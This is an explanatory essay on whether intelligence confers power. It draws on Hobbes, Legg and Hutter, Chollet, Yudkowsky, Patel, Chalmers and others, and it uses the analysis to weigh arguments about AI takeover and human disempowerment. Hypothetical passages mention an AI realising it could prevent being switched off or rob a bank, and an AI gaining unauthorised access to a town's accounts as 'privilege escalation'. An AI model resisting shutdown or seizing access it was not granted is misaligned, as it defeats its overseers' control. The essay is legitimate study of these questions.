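# Is Intelligence a Source of Power in Its Own Right?

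## What it would mean for intelligence to be a source of power

Intelligence, roughly the capacity to learn, reason and choose actions that work, is one explanation people give for why one person, country or species gets its way over another. Others are strength, charm, money, allies and high office. Whether intelligence gives power by itself, or only to someone who already has some of those other things, is an old question in political philosophy, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a practical one. *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*, a short question on an online forum, says that most arguments that AI could threaten human survival assume that control over the world rises rapidly with intelligence. Its author had not seen anyone try to quantify the relationship.

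If a water engineer in a mid-sized town became much more intelligent, she would find leaks that her colleagues miss and could learn the town's accounts in a weekend. If she became more charming instead, she would find no more leaks than before, but the council would fund her repairs and her colleagues would stay late to do them. With ten million pounds instead, she could hire people to find leaks and buy much else. If she were elected mayor, she could order the repairs for as long as her term lasted, without being especially clever, rich or likeable.

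If she were alone on an uninhabited island with each of these gifts in turn, intelligence would still help her find water, but she would have nobody to charm, nothing to buy and no town to govern. In a foreign city the order changes again. Charm recovers most of its value, money is worth as much as the local banks will honour, and being mayor of a town elsewhere gives her almost no power. These examples don't settle the question. The island favours intelligence because it removes the people through whom the other gifts work, and very few people live in such isolation.

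### Power to and power over

The engineer can act only on things while she is on the island, but in the town she can also act through people. Philosophers use *power to* for the capacity to do things or bring them about, and *power over* for the capacity to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces power over to the sociologist Max Weber and the political scientist Robert Dahl. Weber defined power as the probability that someone could carry out his own will despite resistance, and Dahl said that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin instead understood power as power to, and pointed out that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able".

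Theorists disagree about how power over relates to power to. Amy Allen and Steven Lukes treat power over, the ability to impose one's will on others, as one variety of power to. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the word "power" has two meanings that should not be merged. The inclusive reading is more useful for a question about intelligence. On this reading, power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes one might want, and getting others to act is one way of doing so. This definition includes the obedience that most of politics depends on, without ruling out in advance the hermit inventor, whom no one obeys.

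Power in this sense is a capacity, so a mayor who never uses her veto still has power. Power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep power, is a matter of motive. Many people have the motive without the capacity, and some have the capacity without the motive.

Arguments about AI can fail by confusing power to with power over. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales 2024) examines the argument that AI systems will acquire power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose power. Bales explains that this argument uses "power" in two senses. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power to, since money, energy and computing help with almost any goal. But power to can grow for everybody at once. A researcher who cures cancer may get rich, and her patients gain years in which to do things. Bales says that only power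 over needs a loser, though his own discussion suggests that even this is slightly too strong. He borrows from Allen the example of an honourable basketball coach, who directs a willing team for its own good and disempowers nobody. Power over others disempowers them when it is illegitimate, which Bales calls domination.

The two reinforce each other. According to Bales, controlling other people's labour makes more things achievable and stops those people from interfering with what one already has. In the other direction, someone who gathers land or money simply to get things done may leave less for everyone else.

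### Wentworth's three notions

*Three Notions of “Power”*, by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, instead divides power into three kinds. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had *dominance*, the top place in a ranking of who backs down before whom, but not much *bargaining power*, the ability to get things from others in trade. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to him, and he sent them home with gifts often worth more than the ones they had brought. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had a lot of bargaining power but little dominance. Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, when it had 13 employees, so he had a great deal of money but very few people to command. Wentworth calls the third kind *getting what you want*, and his example is Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer. During a smallpox epidemic in 1774, the year Louis XV of France died of the disease,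 Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a much milder disease, because he knew that milkmaids who caught it never got smallpox afterwards.

The king could not have bought the farmer's knowledge of how to prevent smallpox. A few people may have had it, but a buyer could not have told them from the charlatans. Money and command work only on tasks that can be delegated, and Wentworth argues that some steps cannot be. He adds that this kind of ability, unlike money, cannot be converted to other uses, so knowing how to prevent smallpox does not help someone prove a theorem. He suggests one possible general version, skill at problems that nobody yet understands, which is about as close as his scheme comes to intelligence. Jesty is a less clear example of this skill than he seems, because his discovery depended on living among milkmaids as well as on drawing an inference.

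One reader of Wentworth's post objected that Jesty's case leaves out physical control. A person with a powerful gun can defeat a charging bear without doing anything clever, and a blacksmith with a workshop is more often short of iron and time than of ideas. This reader would instead sort power into relating, understanding and control. Another reader thought Wentworth had it backwards in expecting highly capable agents to make little use of dominance, since law, taxes and defence depend on it.

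### What one carries, what one has and what others grant

People were classifying the sources of power long before they worried about AI. The best-known list is in the tenth chapter of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes defines a man's power as his "present means; to obtain some future apparent good". Some of these means are "natural", such as extraordinary strength, good looks ("form"), prudence, arts, eloquence, liberality and nobility. Others are "instrumental", such as riches, reputation, friends and good luck, which people get through their natural powers or by fortune and then use to get more power. Power therefore grows faster as it accumulates. The nearest thing to intelligence on the list is prudence, practical judgement that comes from experience, and Hobbes gives it no special place among the natural powers.

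A modern version of the sorting needs three terms. A *trait* is a property of the agent itself, such as intelligence, charm or strength. A *resource* is something an agent can use and could lose without itself changing, such as tools, land or money. *Granted power* depends on other people or institutions recognising the holder. Office is the clearest example. *3 Types of Power in Negotiation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, calls it "role power" and distinguishes it from the power a negotiator has because she can walk away and do nearly as well elsewhere. A password also counts, because whoever runs the system can cancel it. Resources and granted power overlap a good deal. A bank balance is a resource, but it is worth something only as long as the bank and the courts agree about whose it is, whereas a sack of grain feeds whoever is holding it.

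Hobbes's own examples don't fit neatly into these categories. He lists nobility as a natural power, but then says that it is power only in commonwealths where it carries privileges, which makes it a grant. He says eloquence is power "because it is seeming prudence", so it works through what listeners believe about the speaker. He rates the sciences as "small power" because only someone who already has a fair amount of science can recognise it in anyone else.

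Sandra Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, takes remarks like these as signs that Hobbes changed his mind. In his earlier books he identified a person's power with their faculties, and treated riches and friends as conduits or indicators of those faculties. By *Leviathan*, on her reading, an ability counts as power only so far as other people recognise it and help, or at least don't interfere. A scientist who could transform nature has no power if her neighbours thwart her, while a reputation for some quality brings real power even if the person lacks it. If Field's Hobbes is right, nobody who lives among other people has any power that is purely a trait. Traits could still make a difference, because a scientist gets more done than a fool when nobody thwarts either of them.

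Hobbes claims in chapter 13 that nature has made people nearly equal in body and mind. The weakest man can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". Setting science aside, Hobbes finds people even more equal in mind than in body, because prudence is only experience and equal time gives it equally to all. His evidence is that everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, but contentment is a poor measure of wisdom. If he is right anyway, differences in prudence are too small to explain why some people rule and others obey. But secret machination is itself a use of wit. The weak man can kill the strong one partly through cunning and partly through allies, and Hobbes does not say how far either would get him alone.

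### Separable, sufficient, dominant

"Intelligence is a source of power" can mean at least three things. Let *P*(*i*, *r*) be the power an agent ends up with if its starting intelligence is *i* and everything else it starts with (other traits, resources, granted power) is at level *r*.

- Intelligence is a **separable source** if *P* changes when *i* changes and *r* stays fixed.
- It is a **sufficient source** if *P* is substantial when *i* is high and *r* is close to nothing.
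- It is a **dominant source** if *P* with high *i* and poor *r* is greater than *P* with ordinary *i* and excellent *r*.

"Fixed" has to mean fixed at the start. If the engineer earns a fortune over ten years because of her new intelligence, the fortune is part of the effect of that intelligence, and an analyst who held her bank balance constant throughout would miss it. The answer can therefore depend on how long after the change one measures her power.

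In surgery, the separable claim holds but the sufficient one fails. If two surgeons have the same operating theatre, nurses and patients, the more intelligent one saves more lives, but would save almost nobody without the theatre, nurses and instruments. The island example shows sufficiency without dominance. A clever castaway who lands with nothing works out how to get water, fire and shelter, and within a month can do most of what there is to do there. Five dull men with rifles can still row ashore and take the shelter.

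Even the separable claim can fail, since a cleverer player has no better chance in a fair lottery. Much also depends on how "intelligence" is defined. If the word already covers charm, nobody can vary intelligence while holding charm fixed. Häggström (2021) recounts an objection by Müller and Cannon that a standard argument for AI risk uses two rival definitions of intelligence at once.

The forum question about returns to intelligence concerns the dominant claim. Its author thinks arguments for AI risk require that one highly intelligent agent could overcome human advantages in numbers, looks and computing power by manipulating people or hacking. The author suggests checking how the number of software flaws researchers find varies with their intelligence, or comparing the intelligence of successful politicians with their height and looks. Both would be worth knowing, but they would mostly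 test the separable claim within the human range, and the results might not hold for an agent far outside it.

The sides are clearer in the dispute over whether intelligence is sufficient for power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can keep capability from turning into power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says many of the limits on AI systems' power lie outside the systems themselves. Someone could agree with all of that and still hold that a more intelligent system gets more done in the same position.

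### Individuals, groups and species

Each of the three claims can also be true at one level and false at another. Among individuals, much of power is comparative. Field reports that the early Hobbes said power is no more than the excess of one person's power over another's, and she illustrates this with two people racing for an apple, where the slower one's speed gets him nothing. A person who becomes cleverer wins more such races, but if everybody becomes equally cleverer, nobody wins more of them. They may still all gain by learning to plant apple trees.

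A group's power depends on things that no member has alone, such as agreement and shared expectations. Hobbes thought the greatest human power was that of many people who unite by consent under a single will, as in a state. Field explains that even a ruler who is not a great fighter can command soldiers, judges and executioners, because each of them obeys in the expectation that the others will too. A committee of brilliant people may lose to a less intelligent one if they cannot agree and their rivals can.

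Narayanan and Kapoor point out that modern humans differ little in biology from their remote ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. They conclude that humans as a species owe their power to technology rather than to intelligence. Better brains cannot explain the rise in human power, since brains stayed roughly the same while knowledge and tools changed. But the comparison leaves open whether a species with worse brains could have made the tools at all.

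Individuals and humanity as a whole can also lose power separately. Bales uses *disenfranchisement* to mean humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A human dictator could take power from nearly every individual without disenfranchising humanity in this sense, because a human would still be making those decisions. Conversely, people might happily go on running their own daily lives after AI systems had taken over the larger decisions.

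Two popular inferences are therefore unsafe: inferring from humans' dominance over chimpanzees that the cleverest human will dominate other humans, and inferring from how rarely professors run countries that a cleverer species would fail to run a planet. AI agents are hard to classify as individuals, groups or species because developers can run many copies of one system at the same time, and Bales concedes that it is unclear how to count them. One copy answering email in an office looks like an individual, while a million copies working together look more like a group, or perhaps a new species.

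## Definitions of intelligence and how much power each contains

Nobody can say how much power intelligence gives an agent, whether a person, a country or a million copies of one AI system, without first defining intelligence. The AI researcher Shane Legg catalogued 71 definitions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about dangers from advanced AI, reviewed them in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* and dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts".

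Some definitions of intelligence already include power. If being intelligent means getting what you want, then "intelligence gives power" is nearly true by definition. Under a definition that leaves power out, such as being good at puzzles, the same sentence is an empirical claim that might be false.

Four agents help to distinguish the definitions. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor. Joseph Stalin ruled the Soviet Union. An imaginary heir with no particular talent inherits a hundred million pounds at 21. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

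### The general factor behind IQ scores

The psychologist Charles Spearman found that scores for reasoning, language, spatial thinking and spotting patterns all correlate positively, so people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. He called what the scores share the general factor, or *g*. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains that a tester can estimate someone's *g* from their scores on a range of tasks, which is what an IQ test collects.

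An IQ score shows how a person ranks against others. Psychologists first calculated it by dividing a child's mental age by her real age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Testers now fit the scores to a bell curve with an average of 100. If everybody in a country became cleverer by the same amount, the average would return to 100 once testers updated their norms, even though the country might get much more done.

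Defining intelligence as performance on an IQ test includes almost no power in the definition. Candidates can't use their phones, friends or money, they all get the same amount of time, and nothing that happens outside the room affects their scores. IQ scores predict how well people do at school, but researchers had to discover that, and they could have found the opposite. Under this definition, the claim that intelligence gives power therefore needs evidence.

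*g* is hard to apply to machines because it is a correlation among human abilities. Deep Blue can only play chess, so there is nothing to correlate. Some IQ tests include mental arithmetic and remembering strings of digits, which even a cheap computer does perfectly without being considered intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that a rank within a human group is of little use for a machine whose abilities might lie far outside that group's range.

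Some psychologists include success in their definition of intelligence. Robert Sternberg defines "successful intelligence" as skill at achieving whatever one wants in life, given the society one lives in. Stalin was highly intelligent by that definition. Defining intelligence this way therefore predates the argument about AI.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and his co-author Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would work for a human, a dog or a program. They looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk, calls this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into a formula:

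Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- **π** is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each action the agent might take next.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will receive. Reward is just a number, and the agent's goal is to collect as much of it as possible, so whoever sets the rewards sets the task.
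- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The environments are such that this total never goes above 1.
- **E** is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment gets. Every extra bit halves it, so a ten-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand and a twenty-bit one about one in a million.
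- **Υ(π)**, a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one guessing game, two coins are tossed each round, and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. Guessing "one" every time is best if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes her guess. Υ is, in effect, a player's average result over every possible game of this general kind, with simpler games counting for more.

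The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to an infinite total. Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests reward the same preference. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that the weighted total measures performance in decision making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

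The disagreement matters for power because an agent could be hopeless at a succession struggle in a national capital and lose almost nothing from its score on Legg and Hutter's measure. The measure gives less weight to tasks that take more bits to describe. Chess takes enough bits that its weight is tiny, and a succession struggle must take far more bits than chess. Deep Blue plays chess superbly but is useless at everything else, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude program that records which actions have worked before and usually repeats the best one.

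Legg and Hutter also distinguish intelligent choices from successful ones. An intelligent agent makes the choices most likely to succeed given what it knows, even if they turn out badly. In their example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes every time, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern may say no and survive by luck. Some people reach high office through similar luck.

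Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure gives K for every environment. Υ is a definition rather than a test, so any statement about a person's universal intelligence, including Stalin's, is an informed guess.

### Learning quickly and wasting little

François Chollet, another AI researcher, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as "skill-acquisition efficiency": how much skill a system gains over some range of tasks, given its starting knowledge (priors), its practice (experience) and how different the new tasks are from the ones it practised on (generalisation difficulty). He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, because a system can reach any level of it with enough practice or built-in knowledge. If two students get the same mark in Italian, one after a month and the other after three years, they have the same skill, but the first is more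 intelligent. Deep Blue's programmers gave it its skill, so it has almost no intelligence by this definition. A politician who outmanoeuvres his rivals after thirty years of practice may also be more skilled than they are without being more intelligent.

On this definition, intelligence leads to power only if a quick learner has access to something worth learning and then a chance to use it.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, agrees with Chollet that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet put his definition into practice in the ARC-AGI tests, which consist of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that these tests may measure only a knack for one class of puzzle. If so, we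 would learn even less about power from the scores than from *g*.

Yudkowsky proposed a different kind of efficiency in an October 2008 post. He starts from *optimization power*, roughly how far an agent can push the world towards outcomes that it ranks highly and that would rarely happen by chance. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, intelligence is this power divided by the resources needed, or by how much earlier optimization went into building the system. He also requires the agent to do well in more than one domain, so a beaver does not qualify even though it builds excellent dams. The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

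If intelligence is optimization power divided by resources, then optimization power is intelligence multiplied by resources. By this definition, intelligence gives little power without resources. Stalin changed more of the world than Trevithick did, but he used an army, a police force and a treasury to do it, so his greater power does not by itself show greater intelligence. An heir who spends a hundred million pounds on being comfortable scores low on intelligence because he achieves little with large resources.

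Stalin's score depends on the starting date. Counting from 1922, when he became general secretary of the Communist Party, lowers his score because he already had large resources. If we count from his birth as the son of a Georgian cobbler, he started with almost nothing and came to rule an empire, which puts his score among the highest in history. He was also very lucky, and a ratio of results to resources can't separate luck from skill in a single life.

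Dividing results by resources also causes problems. If the divisor is everything an agent owns, giving someone a million pounds lowers her measured intelligence. Dividing only by what she needed for the task avoids this, but results rarely rise in proportion to resources. A general with twice the troops, for example, does not take twice the territory. An early critic of the post wanted to replace the division with a production function, a rule for how output changes as each input changes and the others stay fixed. This is a better way to study what intelligence adds, but someone must decide which input counts as intelligence.

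### The difference between humans and mice

Yudkowsky later gave a much looser answer, with his co-author Nate Soares. In *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on AI risk, they agree that clever people often don't run things and that politicians, executives and pop stars do. By intelligence, they say, they mean "the property that separates humans from mice". The property includes whatever lets people walk on the moon, but also whatever lets an orator move a crowd to tears and a soldier aim a rifle. (Whether charm really belongs in there is a separate argument.)

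Nearly everyone has this property, including Trevithick, Stalin and the heir, so the definition distinguishes between species but not between individuals. This is a fair answer to anyone who offers the unworldly professor as a counterexample to the claim that intelligence gives power. But it also means that brilliant statesmen are no evidence for the claim, so its defenders have to rely on comparisons between species.

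The definition also treats intelligence as whatever in human brains makes the difference, without saying what that is. It might be a general ability to solve problems, or it might just as well be a collection of abilities, such as speech and a talent for imitation, that are useful mainly when thousands of people use them together.

The table grades the four agents by each definition. The grades are untested guesses based on what the definitions include and what is known of the two real men.

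| | Trevithick | Stalin | The heir | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General factor (*g*) | High | Probably above average | Average | Does not apply |
| Universal intelligence | Human level or a little above | Human level, with no credit for office | Human level, with no credit for money | Very low |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | High | Unknown | Average | About nil |
| Results relative to resources | High in engineering, poor in business | Very high from birth, lower from 1922 | Low | High at chess, nil elsewhere |
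| What separates humans from mice | Has it | Has it | Has it | Lacks it |
| *Power actually held* | *Little* | *Enormous* | *Considerable* | *None* |

The bottom row doesn't match any row above it. Stalin comes clearly first only by Yudkowsky's ratio, and only with a favourable starting date.

### Patel's dilemma

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes a conversation that went wrong for him. Someone asked him what intelligence was, and he gave more or less Legg and Hutter's answer, the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. In that case, the other person said, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel thought the objection was right. His post, from May 2026, contains an argument that one can lay out like this:

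1. "Intelligence" means either the ability to reach one's goals across many domains or skill at abstract reasoning.
2. If it means the ability to reach one's goals, the most powerful people are the most intelligent, and Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.
3. On that meaning, "intelligence gives power" is also true by definition, so it tells us nothing about the world.
4. If it means skill at abstract reasoning, the most powerful people do not have the most of it.
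5. So the claim that intelligence gives power is either empty or, at least where great power is concerned, false.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. On this view, Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority.

The claim about abstract reasoning is probably true, but it shows less than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence and power each follow a bell curve in a population of a million, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, which is strong for anything to do with human success. The most powerful person would then have an expected IQ of about 136. More than 7,000 people would have a higher IQ, and the highest would be above 170. An observer who only compared the most powerful person with those thousands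 might conclude that intelligence hardly mattered, despite the strong correlation across the population.

A reader of Patel's post made the same point without the arithmetic, asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader said that intelligence can still be a strong input even if other traits, such as charisma, appetite for power and willingness to take risks, also matter. So Patel's evidence counts against intelligence as a dominant source of power but does little to weaken the claim that it is a separable one.

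The premise about Stalin is weaker because it replaces the *ability* to reach goals with having reached them, or with being well placed to reach them now. Judging intelligence by results alone leads to strange conclusions. Legg and Hutter, discussing how to test animals, wrote that if the test were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

### Starting everyone from the same position

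The natural reply to Patel is that his informal definition leaves out part of Legg and Hutter's formal one, in which every agent faces the same set of environments with the same weights. An agent starts with a party, a secret police or a famous name only if the environment gives those things to every agent that enters it. Stalin's universal intelligence is what his way of choosing actions would achieve on average across all those environments, only a few of which include the office of general secretary. His score reflects whatever ability he had to rise to such an office, but not the fact that he held it.

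Someone's actual power, *P*(*i*, *r*) in the earlier notation, depends on *r*, which is everything she starts with besides her intelligence. Universal intelligence is more like an average of *P* over an enormous range of starting positions, the same range for everybody. An average over all positions can differ from the result in one of them, so it is no longer true by definition that the more intelligent agent has more power in a particular position.

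An agent with higher universal intelligence can still have less power in the world it lives in. Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with a weight of 1/2 and a more complicated one with a weight of 1/4. Anna can expect a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one. Ben can expect 0.5 and 0.8. Anna's weighted total is 0.475 and Ben's is 0.45, so Anna is more intelligent by this measure. But if they live in the complicated environment, Ben can expect eight times as much reward as Anna. Whether high universal intelligence brings power on Earth in this century therefore depends on what Earth is like, which is an empirical question.

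The definition is still partly circular. An agent's score is a total across environments, so an agent that scores higher than another must do better in at least one of them. The claim that "intelligence helps an agent get what it wants somewhere" is therefore true by definition rather than an empirical finding.

It is also hard to say where the agent stops and its position begins. Stalin's office was clearly part of his position. His memory of who had done what for whom is harder to place, since he carried it in his head but collected it through his job. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) remarks in a footnote to *The Singularity* that there is no sharp line between circumstances that stop someone from using a capacity and circumstances that mean she never had it, and that a shortage of resources could count as either. He adds that this won't matter much for his purposes, but it matters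 a great deal here, because an AI agent with a search engine can do many things that it can't do without one, and people will disagree about whether the search engine has made it more intelligent or only better equipped.

Finally, the equal start makes "intelligence gives power" a real question, but it doesn't specify how large the effect must be, so even a tiny one would make the claim true.

### Measuring one thing and concluding another

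It helps to have names for the two meanings that Patel set against each other. Intelligence in the *narrow* sense is the abstract reasoning and learning ability that IQ tests measure. Intelligence in the *broad* sense is whatever makes an agent effective at choosing actions that reach its goals in many kinds of situation, and that includes dealing with people. Both are respectable ideas. The mistake, which philosophers call equivocation, is to use one in the first half of an argument and the other in the second:

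- AI systems are rapidly becoming more intelligent, as tests of mathematics and programming show.
- An agent far more intelligent than humans could get its way against them.
- So if this goes on, AI systems will be able to get their way against us.

The evidence for the opening line concerns intelligence in the narrow sense, or something narrower still, while the second line is plausible in the broad sense. Patel makes this charge when he complains that people conflate AI systems that seek power with those that are superb at science and technology. He says developers are making their systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that being good at those tasks is not strongly correlated with power.

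Definitions of superintelligence make it easy to count power as part of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the present debate, uses the word for any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. If persuasion and political strategy are domains of interest, such an intellect is better than us at them by definition. It is then almost certain that a superintelligence would be formidable, but uncertain that people will build one, and adding up scores on programming tests doesn't settle whether they will.

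Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that Bostrom never gives a measurable definition of intelligence, and suggests looking at particular tasks instead. He picks prediction, since it helps with almost any goal and is part of hacking and of manipulating people. An agent can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and hardware limits their speed. On Benthall's model, an agent can't improve its starting assumptions by thinking, and it has to get data from outside. Even a brilliant agent can't forecast a village election without news from the village. Benthall infers that worries about an AI rapidly improving itself into dominance are misplaced. That goes too far, because an agent with an internet connection can get plenty of data. But he is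 right that part of what the broad sense counts as intelligence depends on access to data, which other people can sometimes refuse.

#### Chalmers's correlation condition

Chalmers offers the best repair of the argument. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. For simplicity, he first assumes a single scale on which every system has an intelligence value. He knows that many people will reject this assumption, and he also gives a version of the argument without it. That version relies on a capacity that grows because systems with more of it can build successors with still more. A growing capacity is of little interest by itself, so Chalmers also requires it to correlate with capacities we care about.

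The repaired argument no longer depends on what "intelligence" means. If the growing capacity is skill at designing AI systems, and the capacity we care about is the ability to win over a parliament, someone has to show that an increase in the first brings an increase in the second. A correlation with skill at proving theorems would not show this.

The case for expecting such correlations rests partly on *g*. In humans, very different mental abilities tend to rise and fall together, so there is some reason to expect a system that is excellent at engineering to be good at strategy. But a correlation can hold for reasons that don't carry over to machines. Taller schoolchildren tend to have larger vocabularies because they are older, and making a child taller wouldn't improve their vocabulary. Human abilities may go together because human brains share a design and an upbringing, and Deep Blue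 shows that at least some machine abilities can grow without others.

Patel himself provides another way to meet the condition by granting that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has. If so, social and political abilities don't have to come with coding ability, because developers could train for them separately. Chalmers's condition would then fail for coding, but the conclusion might still come true by other means and perhaps at a different time.

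#### General and instrumental intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) make another charge of equivocation, one that does not involve IQ. They examine an argument with two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals (Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*). They think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". The orthogonality thesis is true of *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. But they argue that a system could get out of human control only if it had *general* intelligence like ours, and that beings with general intelligence can think about their goals and change them.

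Müller and Cannon's main illustration is a program far stronger than today's best players of the board game Go. A program that thinks only about moves on the board is not dangerous. To become dangerous, it has to think beyond the game and realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a system that can realise these things wouldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

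Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An agent can consider an idea without being driven to accept it, and more intelligence makes people less likely to accept false ideas, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then "killing all humans is bad, other things being equal" is false, and a very intelligent Go program would see that. The program can understand our ethics perfectly well and have no reason to adopt it. Häggström admits that this argument might fail if there are objective moral truths, and he leaves that question partly open.

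As a point about danger, the exchange depends on those moral truths. It matters less as a point about power, because an agent that thinks hard and decides to be good can still get its way. Müller and Cannon are discussing what a very capable agent would want, but their observation about stepping outside the game does bear on power. Deep Blue could have been a thousand times stronger at chess and still been unable to stop anyone from unplugging it. But an agent that can move between domains as they describe already has much of what the broad sense requires, whether or not it ever questions its goals.

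#### Replacing intelligence with capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop using the word "intelligence". They complain that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded thinking about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they split intelligence into *capability*, what a system can do, and *power*, the ability to modify one's environment. They use the split to argue that people will still have work to do, and control to exercise, alongside very capable AI. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" (quoted in a critical review, *AI is Not Normal Technology*).

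Separating capability from power is useful because anyone who moves from "the system can do more" to "the system controls more" then has to argue for that step. It also deals with Patel's puzzle about Stalin, who had vast power but, as far as anyone knows, unremarkable capability. Finally, it makes it possible to describe a highly capable system that people keep in a weak position, which is hard to do with a definition that combines the two.

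Capability and power can be defined separately and still be linked in practice, just as heat and pressure are different concepts but heating a sealed tin raises the pressure inside it. Some capabilities, such as bargaining, finding flaws in security software and persuading officials, are capabilities for getting power. A system good enough at these would have ways to change its position that a system good only at protein chemistry would lack. Whether it succeeded would also depend on the officials, who might give it access to the accounts because it had made a good case, or refuse because they had a rule against it. We can't predict which they would do from a definition of capability.

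## Intelligence as the ability to gain options and privileges

In *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a February 2025 essay on the online forum LessWrong, Cole Wyeth treats the ability to gain unauthorised power as the mark of intelligence. For example, an AI system that finds its own way into a town's accounts has gained power that nobody meant it to have, whereas a system that receives the password from the council has been granted that power.

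### Locks and keys

Wyeth thinks people collect power by reshaping the world until it is "full of locks to which you are the key". A rich woman can move millions because she, or whoever made her rich, has set up banks and companies to respond to her password, signature and face. These would give her no power if the bank didn't check for them. Wyeth calls this *keyholder power*. It includes most granted power, as well as bank balances.

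The key need not be secret. Aristocrats recognise one another by their manners, and Wyeth suspects that golf serves the same purpose for powerful Americans, since getting good at it takes money and free time. In fantasy novels, the rightful king often rules because of his ancestry, even though he has more capable companions.

In computer security, *privilege escalation* means getting more access to a system than its owners intended. Wyeth proposes that intelligence appears as an innate ability to do this, particularly through *side channels*, which are routes that nobody thought of as entrances. For example, a thief might work out a door code from the worn buttons on the keypad. Wyeth's own example from fiction is the wizard, who commands the elements because he has worked out their rules.

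One of Wyeth's readers pointed to *capability-based security*, a way of building computer systems around digital keys that people can share but not forge. In a world built entirely on that principle, being clever would not get anyone past a lock without a key. But someone who holds a key can still be tricked or persuaded into sharing it, and the reader added that almost nothing physical is impossible to forge.

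#### Power grows from power

Wyeth warns against treating intelligence as the speed at which power grows. Like Hobbes, he thinks that power leads to more power, and he adds that in most situations it grows at a rate roughly proportional to how much one already has, as money does at compound interest.

An heir might start with £100 million and earn 5 per cent a year, while a cleverer woman starts with £10,000 and earns 7 per cent. She would overtake him after about 488 years. At 20 per cent a year, which hardly any investor keeps up for long, she would still need 69 years. If power grows like this, someone with one lifetime gains little from a slightly better rate of growth and needs a jump, such as an invention, a coup or a theft.

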